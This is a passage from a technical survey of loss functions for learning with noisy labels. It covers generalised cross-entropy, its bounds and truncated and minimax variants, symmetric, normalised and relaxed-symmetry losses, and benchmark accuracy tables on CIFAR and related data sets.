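CE trains quickly but fits wrong labels, while MAE resists wrong labels but often fails to train when there are many classes. Generalised cross-entropy (GCE), which Zhang and Sabuncu proposed in 2018, is a family of losses between the two. The loss on a label to which the model gives probability p_y is

(1 − p_y^q)/q,

where the user chooses q between 0 and 1. At q = 1 this is MAE, written as 1 − p_y. As q approaches 0, it becomes CE. The reason is that p_y^q equals e^(q log p_y), which is close to 1 + q log p_y when q is small, so the fraction is close to −log p_y. Zhang and Sabuncu used q = 0.7 in their main comparisons.

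| p_y | CE (q near 0) | GCE, q = 0.7 | 1 − p_y (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.25 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 1.42 | 1.00 |

*Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* (2025) writes the same loss as (1 − e^(−qr))/q, where r is the cross-entropy on the example. The loss is close to r when r is small and approaches 1/q as r grows, which is about 1.43 for q = 0.7.

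### Where the formula comes from

GCE is the negative of the Box-Cox transformation of p_y. The statisticians George Box and David Cox introduced this transformation, (u^q − 1)/q, in 1964, before it was used against wrong labels. It includes the logarithm as a limiting case.

*Maximum Lq-Likelihood Estimation* (Ferrari and Yang, 2010) replaces the logarithm in maximum likelihood, the standard method for fitting a statistical model, with this transformation. (Their q is 1 minus the q used here.) This multiplies each observation's influence by a power of its probability under the model, so improbable observations count for less. Ferrari and Yang wanted more precise estimates from small samples, not resistance to wrong data, and accepted some bias in return. With a fixed q the bias never disappears, so they let the method approach ordinary maximum likelihood as the sample grows. Zhang and Sabuncu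 keep q fixed. The bias is acceptable in a classifier because it only has to rank the right class first.

*A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification* (Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) studies the same family under a third name, alpha-loss, which other researchers had introduced to measure how much private information an adversary can infer. Alpha equals 1/(1 − q), so CE has alpha = 1, MAE has infinite alpha, and q = 0.7 corresponds to alpha ≈ 3.33. The paper proves that the two-class version is classification-calibrated for every positive alpha.

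### Sample weights between the two extremes

The derivative of GCE with respect to p_y is −p_y^(q−1). Since p_y changes at the rate p_y(1 − p_y) as the labelled class's score rises, the derivative with respect to that score is −p_y^q(1 − p_y). The sample weight is therefore

p_y^q(1 − p_y),

which is the CE weight multiplied by p_y^q. The table applies this to the partly trained ten-class network from the previous section, which gives a cat picture 0.9 for "cat" and 0.011 for each other class.

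| Loss | Weight if the label is "cat" | Weight if the label is "truck" | Right label's weight divided by wrong label's |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE (q near 0) | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| GCE, q = 0.7 | 0.093 | 0.042 | 2.2 |
| MAE (q = 1) | 0.090 | 0.011 | 8.2 |

GCE protects less than MAE here, but training starts faster. With 100 classes and p_y = 0.01, its weight is 0.039, four times that of MAE. By the rough calculation used earlier, raising p_y from 0.01 to one half takes 39 units of time with GCE, compared with 5.6 for CE and 108 for MAE.

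That is fast enough for CIFAR-100. On clean labels, Ou and Zhang got 70.1% test accuracy from GCE and 71.0% from CE, after tuning GCE for this data set. With 1,000 classes, the same calculation gives 184 units for GCE at q = 0.7, and the starting weight is only 0.008. *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning* reports 13.3% for GCE at this q on the full WebVision data, and 64.9% at q = 0.48, slightly above CE.

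### How far GCE is from symmetric

GCE is not symmetric for any q below 1, so noise can change which classifier has the lowest risk. Zhang and Sabuncu prove a limit on the damage under uniform noise. Let S(f) be the sum of the losses over all k labels, averaged over the inputs. The calculation behind the symmetry theorem gives, for any loss,

R_noisy(f) = (1 − eta k/(k − 1)) R(f) + (eta/(k − 1)) S(f).

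For a symmetric loss, S(f) is a constant. For GCE, the sum for a single prediction is

(k − [p_1^q + ... + p_k^q])/q.

The sum in square brackets is at least 1, because p^q is at least p when p is a probability. It is at most k^(1−q), because p^q is concave in p, which makes the sum largest when all k probabilities are equal. So S(f) lies between (k − k^(1−q))/q and (k − 1)/q. With k = 10 and q = 0.7, S(f) is 11.4 for a uniform guess and 12.9 for a fully confident prediction.

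Now compare the two minimisers. The noisy risk of f_noisy is no higher than that of f_clean, so

(1 − eta k/(k − 1)) [R(f_noisy) − R(f_clean)] ≤ (eta/(k − 1)) [S(f_clean) − S(f_noisy)].

The difference on the right cannot exceed the width of the range, (k^(1−q) − 1)/q. Dividing by the factor on the left, which is positive when eta is below (k − 1)/k, gives

R(f_noisy) − R(f_clean) ≤ eta (k^(1−q) − 1) / (q (k − 1 − eta k)).

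The table shows this limit on the excess clean risk for ten classes.

| q | Loss of a uniform guess | Largest possible loss | Limit at 40% noise | Limit at 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.66 | 3.33 | 1.07 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 0.35 | 3.46 |
| 0.7 | 1.14 | 1.43 | 0.11 | 1.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

With q = 0.7, the limit is useful at 40% noise. At 80% noise, it is about as large as the loss of a uniform guess, so the theorem barely rules out ending up with a classifier that has learned nothing, even if a perfect one exists. For q of 0.5 or less, the limit at 80% noise exceeds the largest possible loss. As q approaches 0, the limit grows without bound, so the theorem gives no guarantee for CE.

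When the choice of classifiers is narrow, GCE can favour the worse one at noise rates near 80%. Suppose the choice is between the two classifiers from the earlier ten-class example, one always right and 99% confident, the other guessing uniformly. Under GCE with q = 0.7, the guesser has the lower noisy risk once the noise rate passes about 81%, compared with 34% under CE and 90% under MAE.

For a model that can represent any function, the limit is far too pessimistic. Suppose the recorded label of some input is i with probability a_i. Setting the derivatives of the expected loss equal to one another shows that the best p_i is proportional to

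a_i^(1/(1−q)).

At q = 0.7 the exponent is 3.33, so a cat picture with label probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 gets predictions of 0.988, 0.006 and 0.006. With ten classes that do not overlap, the minimiser gives the true class a probability of 0.998 at 40% noise and 0.62 at 80% noise. Its excess clean risk is 0.0015 at 40% noise, where the limit is 0.11, and 0.40 at 80% noise, where the limit is 1.14.

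The minimisers of GCE and CE both predict the right class whenever the correct label is the most common one. If GCE predicts better than CE in a very flexible network, the reason must therefore be the finite data or the course of training, not the location of the minimum.

### A built-in noise model

Label noise flattens the label probabilities, and the exponent 1/(1 − q) sharpens them again. Toner and Storkey (2023) show in *Label Noise* that GCE is therefore a form of forward correction. It is equivalent to combining a loss whose minimiser reproduces the label probabilities with the fixed assumption that the noisy probabilities are proportional to the clean ones raised to the power 1 − q.

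With two classes and q = 0.7, this assumption turns clean probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.66 and 0.34. Uniform noise at a rate of 30% has the same effect. But q = 0.7 does not match 30% noise for inputs with other clean probabilities. Undoing that noise takes q = 0.82 when the clean probability is 0.99, and q = 0.60 when it is 0.6.

For two classes, *Being Properly Improper* (Sypherd, Nock and Sankar, 2021) shows that the correct value of alpha = 1/(1 − q) is the log-odds of the clean probability divided by the log-odds of the noisy one, so it varies between inputs even when the noise rate does not. The paper also proves that some fixed alpha above 1 recovers the clean probabilities better than CE when noise pulls them towards one half without crossing it, but the proof does not give the value of that alpha. A badly chosen q makes the minimiser overconfident or underconfident, but it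 does not change the predicted class if the model is flexible enough to reach the minimum at every input.

### Class-conditional noise

The theorem for class-conditional noise is weaker. It assumes that each class's correct label is likelier than any single wrong label and that the lowest clean risk is zero, as in the corresponding theorem for symmetric losses. Then

R_noisy(f_clean) − R_noisy(f_noisy) ≤ ((k^(1−q) − 1)/q) × (the average probability that a label is correct).

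For q = 1, the right-hand side is zero, and f_clean also minimises the noisy risk, as Ghosh and colleagues had proved for MAE. For smaller q, the inequality limits only how far the noisy risk of f_noisy can fall below that of f_clean, not the clean risk of f_noisy, which is what matters to the user.

The inequality is also loose. With ten classes and q = 0.7, the right-hand side is 0.85 when 40% of the labels are wrong. It rises to 1.42 when none are wrong, although the left-hand side is then zero. Because of its zero-risk premise, the inequality does not apply to overlapping classes.

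### Truncated GCE

A wrong label still has some weight under GCE, so the network can fit it over a long training run. Zhang and Sabuncu therefore also propose a truncated version, which is constant whenever p_y is at or below a threshold, which they set at 0.5. An example below the threshold has no gradient and drops out of training.

Truncation narrows the range of S(f), the sum of the losses over all labels. At most one class can have a probability above the threshold of one half, so S(f) can vary by no more than the loss at that threshold, which is 0.55 for q = 0.7. With 100 classes, the range shrinks from 4.26 to 0.55. With ten classes, it shrinks from 1.42 to 0.55. Truncation also reduces the largest possible loss from 1.43 to 0.55, so relative to the scale of the loss, the guarantee is stronger with 100 classes but no stronger with ten.

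Training with this loss from the start would fail, because an untrained network gives almost every label a probability below 0.5. Zhang and Sabuncu instead alternate between two steps:

1. With the set of examples fixed, train the network on them with ordinary GCE.
2. With the network fixed, compute p_y for every training example, and keep only those above the threshold for the next round.

Each step lowers the same objective, in which the difference between each example's GCE loss and the loss at the threshold is multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1. For a fixed network, the best weight is 1 if that difference is negative and 0 if it is positive. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the network trained on all the data for 40 epochs before the first pruning. Pruning then took place every ten epochs, using the network from the epoch with the best validation accuracy. A pruned example can return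 in a later round. In effect, the truncated loss selects examples, and its success depends on how well the partly trained network already separates right labels from wrong ones.

### The 2018 experiments

Zhang and Sabuncu's experiments made GCE a standard baseline but are now mainly of historical interest. They trained a 34-layer residual network (ResNet-34) on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs and on CIFAR-100 for 150, with q = 0.7 throughout. They set aside 10% of the noisy training data for validation and measured accuracy on clean test data at the epoch with the best validation accuracy. They averaged the results over five runs.

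| Data and noise | CE | MAE | Forward, true matrix | Forward, estimated matrix | GCE | Truncated GCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% uniform | 86.98% | 83.72% | 88.63% | 87.99% | 89.83% | 89.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% uniform | 74.14% | 64.21% | 79.12% | 74.96% | 82.54% | 82.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% uniform | 53.82% | 38.63% | 64.30% | 54.64% | 64.07% | 67.92% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% uniform | 37.41% | 7.74% | 44.62% | 19.12% | 53.16% | 54.04% |
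| CIFAR-100, 80% uniform | 18.10% | 3.76% | 24.83% | 8.99% | 29.16% | 29.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% class-conditional | 80.11% | 45.52% | 88.12% | 83.55% | 76.74% | 82.28% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% class-conditional | 42.74% | 8.20% | 70.82% | 34.44% | 47.22% | 47.66% |

Under uniform noise, GCE beats CE by 3 to 16 points and usually beats forward correction, even when forward correction uses the true noise matrix. Knowing the matrix exactly does not stop a network from memorising individual labels. Zhang and Sabuncu point out that if the network can fit every recorded label, forward-corrected CE has the same minimum on the training set as plain CE, as long as each label is most likely to come from its own class.

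The theoretical limit on excess risk does not predict these results. At 80% noise and q = 0.7, the limit is 0.18 for 100 classes and 1.14 for ten, because each wrong class gets fewer labels when there are more classes. Yet GCE's accuracy at that noise rate is 29% on CIFAR-100 and 64% on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 is harder even with clean labels, and the theorem does not account for that.

With 40% class-conditional noise on CIFAR-10, GCE does worse than CE. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that this is because the noise swaps similar classes, so the network may be confident about wrong labels. The sample weights support this explanation. If a network gives a cat picture a probability of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", the weight at q = 0.7 is 0.28 when the label is "cat" and 0.32 when it is "dog". GCE discounts labels with a very low predicted probability, and 0.4 is too high for that. Forward correction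 with the true matrix does far better here because the matrix gives the probability of each class being mislabelled as another, which GCE does not use.

Choosing the best validation epoch hides another weakness. In a separate test, Zhang and Sabuncu trained a small convolutional network for 100 epochs without data augmentation (randomly shifted or mirrored copies of the pictures) and reported accuracy after the last epoch. In one version, 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong. In the other, the corrupted examples were CIFAR-100 pictures with random CIFAR-10 labels, so none of the CIFAR-10 labels was correct for them. The CE results come from an earlier paper with the same set-up.

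| Corrupted examples | CE | MAE | GCE | Truncated GCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures, wrong labels | 62.4% | 74.3% | 64.8% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-100 pictures, random labels | 62.9% | 75.1% | 71.1% | 79.6% |

GCE barely improves on CE in the first row, and MAE beats GCE in both rows. Zhang and Sabuncu attribute this to overfitting long before the last epoch. GCE delays fitting to wrong labels, but whether it prevents this depends on q, the noise rate and the length of training. In their tests with ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, they saw no overfitting with q = 0.7 at noise rates up to 50%, but noisier data needed a larger q.

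### A version that is convex in the scores

The low weight that GCE gives to samples with small p_y protects it against wrong labels but also makes it non-convex. A loss is convex in the soft margin, log(p_y/(1 − p_y)), only if its sample weight never rises as the margin grows. GCE's weight rises until p_y reaches q/(1 + q), which is 0.41 for q = 0.7, and then falls. In *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) attribute GCE's underfitting on difficult data to this non-convexity. They trace the non-convexity to the use of softmax for every q, and replace softmax with a function that depends on q.

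They start from a worst-case problem. Consider all distributions of inputs and labels whose average features for each class are close to those in the training data, and choose the classifier with the lowest expected GCE under the worst of them. The solution turns the scores s_1 to s_k into probabilities by

p_i = [1 + q(s_i + v)]^(1/q),

with the bracket set to zero if it is negative. The number v is the same for all classes and makes the probabilities add up to 1. As q goes to 0, the formula becomes e^(s_i + v), which is softmax. Apart from a penalty on large weights, the training loss is

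−s_y − v.

For softmax, v is minus the logarithm of e^(s_1) + ... + e^(s_k), so the loss is ordinary CE. v also has a simple formula at q = 1. For other values of q it has none, but a computer can find v by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

The loss is convex because v is a concave function of the scores. The sum of the k probabilities is convex in the scores and v together, and v is the largest number that keeps this sum at or below 1. If v_1 meets this limit for one set of scores and v_2 meets it for another, their average meets it for the average of the two sets, so the largest value that meets it for the averaged scores is at least the average of v_1 and v_2. In a deep network, however, the scores are a complicated function of the parameters, so the training problem remains non-convex.

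With an unrestricted model, minimax GCE and ordinary GCE both give class i a probability proportional to a_i^(1/(1−q)), but they weight examples very differently during training. In minimax GCE, the weight is 1 minus the labelled class's share of the total when every probability is raised to the power 1 − q. For the ten-class network that gives "cat" 0.9, the weight at q = 0.7 is 0.71 if the label is "cat" and 0.92 if it is "truck". A wrong label has almost full weight, as it does under CE, but a right label also keeps most of its weight, whereas under CE it falls to 0.10.

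This resembles the unhinged loss, which also relies on a steady gradient from correctly labelled examples. Since v does not depend on the label, the symmetric part of minimax GCE is exactly the unhinged loss, as it is for CE. Minimax GCE as a whole is not symmetric, and the limit derived above for GCE with softmax does not apply when minimax GCE is minimised instead.

Bondugula and colleagues trained ResNet-34 on the CIFAR data and ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They chose q for each loss by cross-validation and again used the model from the epoch with the best validation accuracy. The table gives test accuracy under uniform noise, averaged over five runs.

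| Data | Noise | CE | GCE | Minimax GCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 40% | 87.4% | 89.7% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 90.8% | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 77.3% | 83.8% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 64.7% | 64.8% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 42.3% | 51.4% | 52.7% |

Minimax GCE is 1 to 2 points ahead of GCE on noisy CIFAR-100 and slightly behind on the noisy versions of the other two data sets. Its lead on CIFAR-100 may depend on the training recipe. In 2018, Zhang and Sabuncu got 61.8% from ordinary GCE on CIFAR-100 at 40% noise, nine points more than Bondugula and colleagues got from minimax GCE. Both groups used the same type of network and number of epochs, but Zhang and Sabuncu lowered the learning rate twice during training instead of keeping it fixed.

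The gain in calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, is clearer. At 40% noise, minimax GCE reduced GCE's calibration error from 8.6% to 2.5% on Fashion-MNIST and from 37.2% to 23.5% on CIFAR-100. CE had a lower calibration error on CIFAR-100, 6.1%, but was also much less accurate.

With q fixed at about 0.71, minimax GCE also learned faster than GCE on clean CIFAR-100 and was more accurate on two data sets with real label noise, the first 50 classes of WebVision and the million clothing pictures of Clothing-1M, both of which GCE underfitted. A smaller q eliminated GCE's underfitting on the full WebVision data, so comparing the two losses at a single q probably overstates the benefit of convexity.

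The worst-case problem also gives an upper limit on the classifier's expected MAE, and the error rate is at most twice that MAE. The limit holds if the set of distributions considered includes the true one. But the feature averages that define this set come from the recorded labels, so when labels are wrong, the limit applies to errors measured against the noisy labels rather than the true ones.

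## Other losses that trade robustness against fit

GCE is one of many compromises between CE and MAE. Other designs add a robust term to CE, convert an ordinary loss into a symmetric one, or keep just enough symmetry to tolerate a given amount of noise. Which performs best depends heavily on how the network is trained.

### Adding a robust term to cross-entropy

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, add a second term to CE in which the label and the prediction swap roles. CE is minus the sum, over the classes, of the label's probability times the logarithm of the predicted probability. Reverse CE is minus the sum of the predicted probability times the logarithm of the label's probability. A recorded label gives probability 1 to one class and 0 to the rest. Since log 0 is minus infinity, programs replace it with a constant such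 as −4. The labelled class then adds nothing, because log 1 is zero, and the other classes together add 4(1 − p_y). Reverse CE is therefore a rescaled MAE, and the whole loss is

c1 × (−log p_y) + c2 × (1 − p_y).

The name comes from the symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that stays the same when the two are swapped. The name does not refer to the symmetry condition, which the sum does not satisfy because of its CE term.

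The sample weight is (c1 + c2 p_y)(1 − p_y), which approaches c1 as p_y goes to zero, so a wrong label keeps some influence even when the network gives it almost no probability. How much it keeps depends on c1. For their joint asymmetric loss experiments, Wang and colleagues list c1 = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and c1 = 6 for CIFAR-100, with c2 = 4 for both. If a network gives the right label, "cat", a probability of 0.9 and the wrong label, "truck", 0.011, the right label has 2.6 times the weight of the wrong one with the CIFAR-10 setting, but only 0.16 times with the CIFAR-100 setting, close to the 0.1 of plain CE. At 40% uniform noise, symmetric cross-entropy likewise improved on CE much more on CIFAR-10 (79.7% against 58.1%) than on CIFAR-100 (40.1% against 39.7%).

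The same sum is also used outside image classification. *NLKI* (2025) applies it to small models that answer questions about pictures, and *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks* (2024) adapts it to reinforcement learning.

Taylor cross-entropy, from Feng, Shu and colleagues (2020), in *Can Cross Entropy Loss Be Robust to Label Noise?*, moves between the two losses in whole steps. CE equals the infinite sum

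(1 − p_y) + (1 − p_y)²/2 + (1 − p_y)³/3 + ...

and the loss keeps only the first t terms. One term gives MAE, and more terms bring the loss closer to CE. Only t = 1 is symmetric, but any finite t keeps the loss bounded. The sample weight is (1 − p_y)(1 − (1 − p_y)^t), which for very small p_y is about t times the MAE weight. With 100 classes and t = 6, an untrained network starts with a weight of 0.058, compared with 0.0099 for MAE and 0.039 for GCE at q = 0.7.

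### Dividing by the total over the labels

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, observed that any positive loss becomes symmetric when divided by its own sum over all labels:

L(f(x), y) / [L(f(x), 1) + ... + L(f(x), k)].

These values add up to 1 for every prediction. Applied to CE, the formula gives normalised CE.

Normalised CE resists wrong labels without giving them a small weight. Suppose the same ten-class network gives "cat" 0.9 and every other class 0.011. Under plain CE, the wrong label "truck" pushes the score for "cat" down by 0.90, while the right label pushes it up by 0.10. Under normalised CE, the wrong label pushes it down by 0.0003 and the right label pushes it up by 0.0030. The wrong label still raises the score for "truck" by 0.022, but almost all of this increase is offset by lower scores for the other wrong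 classes.

However, a model can also lower normalised CE by giving other classes tiny probabilities, which increases the denominator, so a wrong prediction can have a lower loss than a correct one. For a picture of a cat, a model that wrongly favours "dog", with probabilities of 0.6 for "dog", 0.4 for "cat" and one in a million for each of the other eight classes, has a loss of 0.0082. A model that correctly gives "cat" 0.7 and divides the rest evenly has a loss of 0.0115.

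Ma and colleagues' remedy is to add a second symmetric loss, usually MAE in the form of reverse CE. A sum of symmetric losses is symmetric, so the guarantee for uniform noise still holds. For CIFAR-100, the settings that Wang and colleagues list amount to

10 × normalised CE + 0.4 × (1 − p_y).

The table shows how strongly each part raises the labelled class's score with 100 classes, if the model divides the remaining probability evenly.

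| p_y | From normalised CE | From MAE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.036 | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 0.011 | 0.100 | 0.111 |
| 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.038 |

Training on a correctly labelled example then goes as follows:

1. In an untrained network, normalised CE provides more than four fifths of the push, which gets p_y moving when MAE alone would leave it almost still.
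2. Once p_y passes about 0.05, MAE provides the larger share. It rewards only a higher p_y, so the model gains little by shrinking the other probabilities instead.
3. By the time p_y reaches one half, MAE provides nine tenths of the push.

For a wrong label, p_y usually stays low, so the MAE part of the gradient stays small. The total gradient starts at 23% of its peak, compared with 4% for MAE alone. On clean CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues got 30.0% accuracy with normalised CE alone and 68.1% with normalised CE plus MAE.

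Ma and colleagues instead credit the balance between an active loss, normalised CE, and a passive one, MAE. Wang and colleagues' results fit the explanation by weights better. On CIFAR-10 with 40% class-conditional noise, normalised CE with MAE scored 77.9%, but AGCE with MAE scored 57.8%, no better than MAE alone, even though AGCE is also active. With the settings used, the slope of AGCE in p_y varies by only 8%, so pairing it with MAE is nearly the same as using MAE twice. Normalised CE with AGCE did about as well as normalised CE with MAE, although both of its losses are active.

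In 2023, Ye and colleagues replaced the MAE half of the pair, an approach that *Active Negative Loss* (2024) develops further. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) traces their new passive losses to two ideas: learning from the labels an example does not have, and flipping a loss vertically. For CE, let A be the largest value the loss can take once the program sets a floor under the probabilities. The flipped loss on class i is A + log p_i, which rises with p_i. Adding it up over the wrong classes and dividing by the total over all classes gives

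1 − (A + log p_y) / [(A + log p_1) + ... + (A + log p_k)].

This loss is symmetric because its values over all k possible labels sum to k − 1. With 100 classes and a probability floor of 10^(−7), the size of its gradient with respect to the labelled class's score grows from 0.0009 at p_y = 0.01 to 0.0032 at p_y = 0.99, whereas MAE's gradient peaks at p_y = 0.5 and then shrinks. Combined with normalised CE, the loss forms the active negative loss ANL-CE.

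### Subtracting the mean over the labels

Subtracting a loss's average over all labels also makes it symmetric, and unlike division it leaves no denominator to inflate. For GCE, Lemire Paquin and colleagues obtain SGCE:

[(p_1^q + ... + p_k^q)/k − p_y^q] / q.

It becomes MAE at q = 1 and the multi-class unhinged loss as q approaches 0. Their other loss, alpha-MAE, was introduced earlier as a mixture of the unhinged loss and MAE. But tuning selected alpha = 2, which gives the unhinged loss a weight of −1 and k(1 − p_y) a weight of 2.

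With 100 classes, for example, rescaling the scores to length 1 limits the softmax probability of any class to between about 0.004 and 0.027. At alpha = 2, the push on the labelled class's rescaled score is 200 p_y(1 − p_y) − 0.99, where p_y is that class's probability. The push is 0.99 for a uniform prediction, 4.2 at the highest possible p_y and −0.26 at the lowest. The loss is still exactly symmetric, but the negative value means that training pushes the model away from labels that already have very low probability, which MAE never does.

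### Relaxing the symmetry condition

The modified squared error in Wang and colleagues' joint asymmetric loss is

[(a − p_y)² + the sum of p_i² over the other classes] / k.

Multiplying this out gives a constant plus

[2a(1 − p_y) + p_1² + ... + p_k²] / k.

So the loss is MAE plus a penalty on confident predictions that ignores the label, and a larger *a* makes the penalty matter less. Their condition for noise tolerance simplifies to requiring that *a* be at least 1 divided by the gap between the probability of the correct label and that of the most likely wrong one. With ten classes and 80% uniform noise, the gap is 0.11, which gives the minimum of 9 mentioned earlier. If 40% of a class's labels move to one other class, the minimum is 5.

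The joint loss adds normalised CE. On CIFAR-100 with 40% class-conditional noise, Wang and colleagues report a lead of about 10 points over the best earlier loss. The new robust term probably does not explain this lead, because with their setting of *a* = 20 the coefficient of 1 − p_y is 0.4, the same as in the older pair of normalised CE and MAE, which scored 41.5%. The remaining differences are a weight of 5 instead of 10 on normalised CE, a very small penalty on confidence, and possibly the regularisation.

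In a second paper, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning*, consider losses that depend only on p_y and divide the steepest slope by the shallowest. They call the result the variation ratio. It is 1 for MAE and infinite for CE. A loss tolerates the noise if its ratio is no larger than the correct label's probability divided by that of the likeliest wrong label. For convex losses, this is Zhou and colleagues' asymmetry condition turned upside down. The three proposed losses are

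- −log(p_y + a), with ratio (1 + a)/a;
- a^(−p_y), with ratio a, which is Zhou and colleagues' exponential loss with a different parameter;
- [log(a p_y + 1) − log 2]²/a, whose ratio approaches 1 as *a* shrinks.

The relaxation helps most when there are many classes and the noise is uniform, because each wrong class then receives few labels. At 80% uniform noise, the ratio may be as high as 2.25 with ten classes and 24.8 with 100. For −log(p_y + a) with 100 classes, *a* can be as small as 0.042, which gives an untrained network a weight of 0.19, about 19 times that of MAE. But a user who doesn't know the noise can't tell which value of *a* is safe. If 40% of a class's labels go to one other class, *a* must be at least 2, and the starting weight falls to 0.005.

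Wang, Zhou and colleagues argue that losses between CE and MAE overfit because their slope in p_y grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. This is a fair criticism of symmetric cross-entropy but a weaker one of GCE, because GCE's gradient with respect to the scores still goes to zero as p_y does.

Hu and Ma (2026) build losses from functions of a single variable in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*. One part of their loss, target separation, subtracts a multiple of the losses on the other classes from the loss on the label. When the multiple is 1/(k − 1), the result is symmetric and equals mean subtraction up to a constant factor. The other part, binary reduction, compares the label y with each other class i by applying a two-class loss to p_y/(p_y + p_i), then averages the results. This part is symmetric whenever the two-class loss is symmetric.

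Binary reduction also removes the dependence on the number of classes that slows MAE. Under softmax, p_y/(p_y + p_i) depends only on the difference between the two classes' scores. If the two-class loss is 1 minus this fraction, binary reduction is an average of sigmoid losses on score differences. These differences are close to zero in an untrained network, so the gradient on the labelled class's score has a magnitude of about 0.25 for any number of classes. Hu and Ma found that target separation alone learned poorly on CIFAR-100N and that mixing in binary reduction helped a lot. Their two mixtures, BEF and BQF, reached 59.2% and 60.3% on CIFAR-100 with 40% class-conditional noise.

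### The 2026 comparison

Lemire Paquin and colleagues compared ten losses. They trained an 8-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, using gradient descent with momentum and lowering the learning rate along a cosine curve. They tuned the weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, separately for each loss, and also tuned q or alpha for their own losses. They did all tuning at 80% uniform noise, with 10% of the training data held out, and kept the same settings for every other kind and level of noise. The tables give test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

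CIFAR-10:

| Loss | Clean | Uniform 40% | Uniform 60% | Uniform 80% | Class-cond. 20% | Class-cond. 30% | Class-cond. 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 93.5 | 69.7 | 51.9 | 32.6 | 85.8 | 81.1 | 75.4 |
| MAE | 88.8 | 84.3 | 77.3 | 47.9 | 84.5 | 66.6 | 58.7 |
| GCE | 93.5 | 74.3 | 56.3 | 39.9 | 86.0 | 80.8 | 75.3 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 93.0 | 87.9 | 79.8 | 22.4 | 90.1 | 85.3 | 76.3 |
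| Normalised CE + MAE | 90.9 | 86.0 | 79.9 | 55.5 | 88.4 | 84.8 | 77.8 |
| Normalised CE + AGCE | 91.1 | 86.2 | 80.1 | 55.6 | 88.5 | 84.8 | 78.6 |
| ANL-CE | 91.7 | 87.3 | 81.1 | 61.3 | 89.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 |
| Unhinged | 93.0 | 86.2 | 76.6 | 50.5 | 88.5 | 83.1 | 76.6 |
| SGCE | 93.1 | 87.6 | 79.6 | 61.1 | 89.4 | 83.2 | 75.4 |
| Alpha-MAE | 92.6 | 88.2 | 81.8 | 62.1 | 90.1 | 86.1 | 77.0 |

CIFAR-100:

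| Loss | Clean | Uniform 40% | Uniform 60% | Uniform 80% | Class-cond. 20% | Class-cond. 30% | Class-cond. 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 77.3 | 47.8 | 29.0 | 14.7 | 63.7 | 55.4 | 45.5 |
| MAE | 16.7 | 7.3 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| GCE | 61.4 | 56.4 | 46.3 | 21.5 | 55.3 | 48.1 | 40.2 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 76.4 | 48.4 | 30.6 | 11.7 | 63.0 | 54.5 | 44.9 |
| Normalised CE + MAE | 68.2 | 58.0 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 62.8 | 55.6 | 42.5 |
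| Normalised CE + AGCE | 68.6 | 59.7 | 48.0 | 24.1 | 64.1 | 56.4 | 44.9 |
| ANL-CE | 70.7 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 28.1 | 66.3 | 59.8 | 45.4 |
| Unhinged | 74.7 | 59.9 | 44.5 | 21.0 | 59.1 | 50.2 | 42.6 |
| SGCE | 74.6 | 63.5 | 50.3 | 31.6 | 60.4 | 49.1 | 41.1 |
| Alpha-MAE | 74.0 | 65.9 | 56.4 | 29.9 | 68.3 | 56.0 | 42.0 |

The robust losses have a large advantage under uniform noise. At 60% uniform noise on CIFAR-100, alpha-MAE scores almost twice as high as CE. The advantage disappears at 40% class-conditional noise on the same data, where CE is nominally first, five points ahead of GCE and three ahead of alpha-MAE, though its lead over ANL-CE is too small to be meaningful. Tuning at 80% uniform noise may have hurt the robust losses here, because settings that suit evenly scattered errors may not suit errors concentrated on one similar class.

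The comparison on human label noise covers fewer losses:

| Loss | CIFAR-10N, majority vote | CIFAR-10N, one worker | CIFAR-10N, worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised CE + MAE | 89.2 | 87.6 | 79.7 | 54.3 |
| Normalised CE + AGCE | 89.3 | 87.9 | 79.9 | 56.0 |
| ANL-CE | 89.7 | 88.7 | 80.2 | 56.4 |
| Unhinged | 90.3 | 88.5 | 77.2 | 54.3 |
| SGCE | 90.6 | 89.2 | 78.5 | 56.3 |
| Alpha-MAE | 90.7 | 89.6 | 81.3 | 59.4 |

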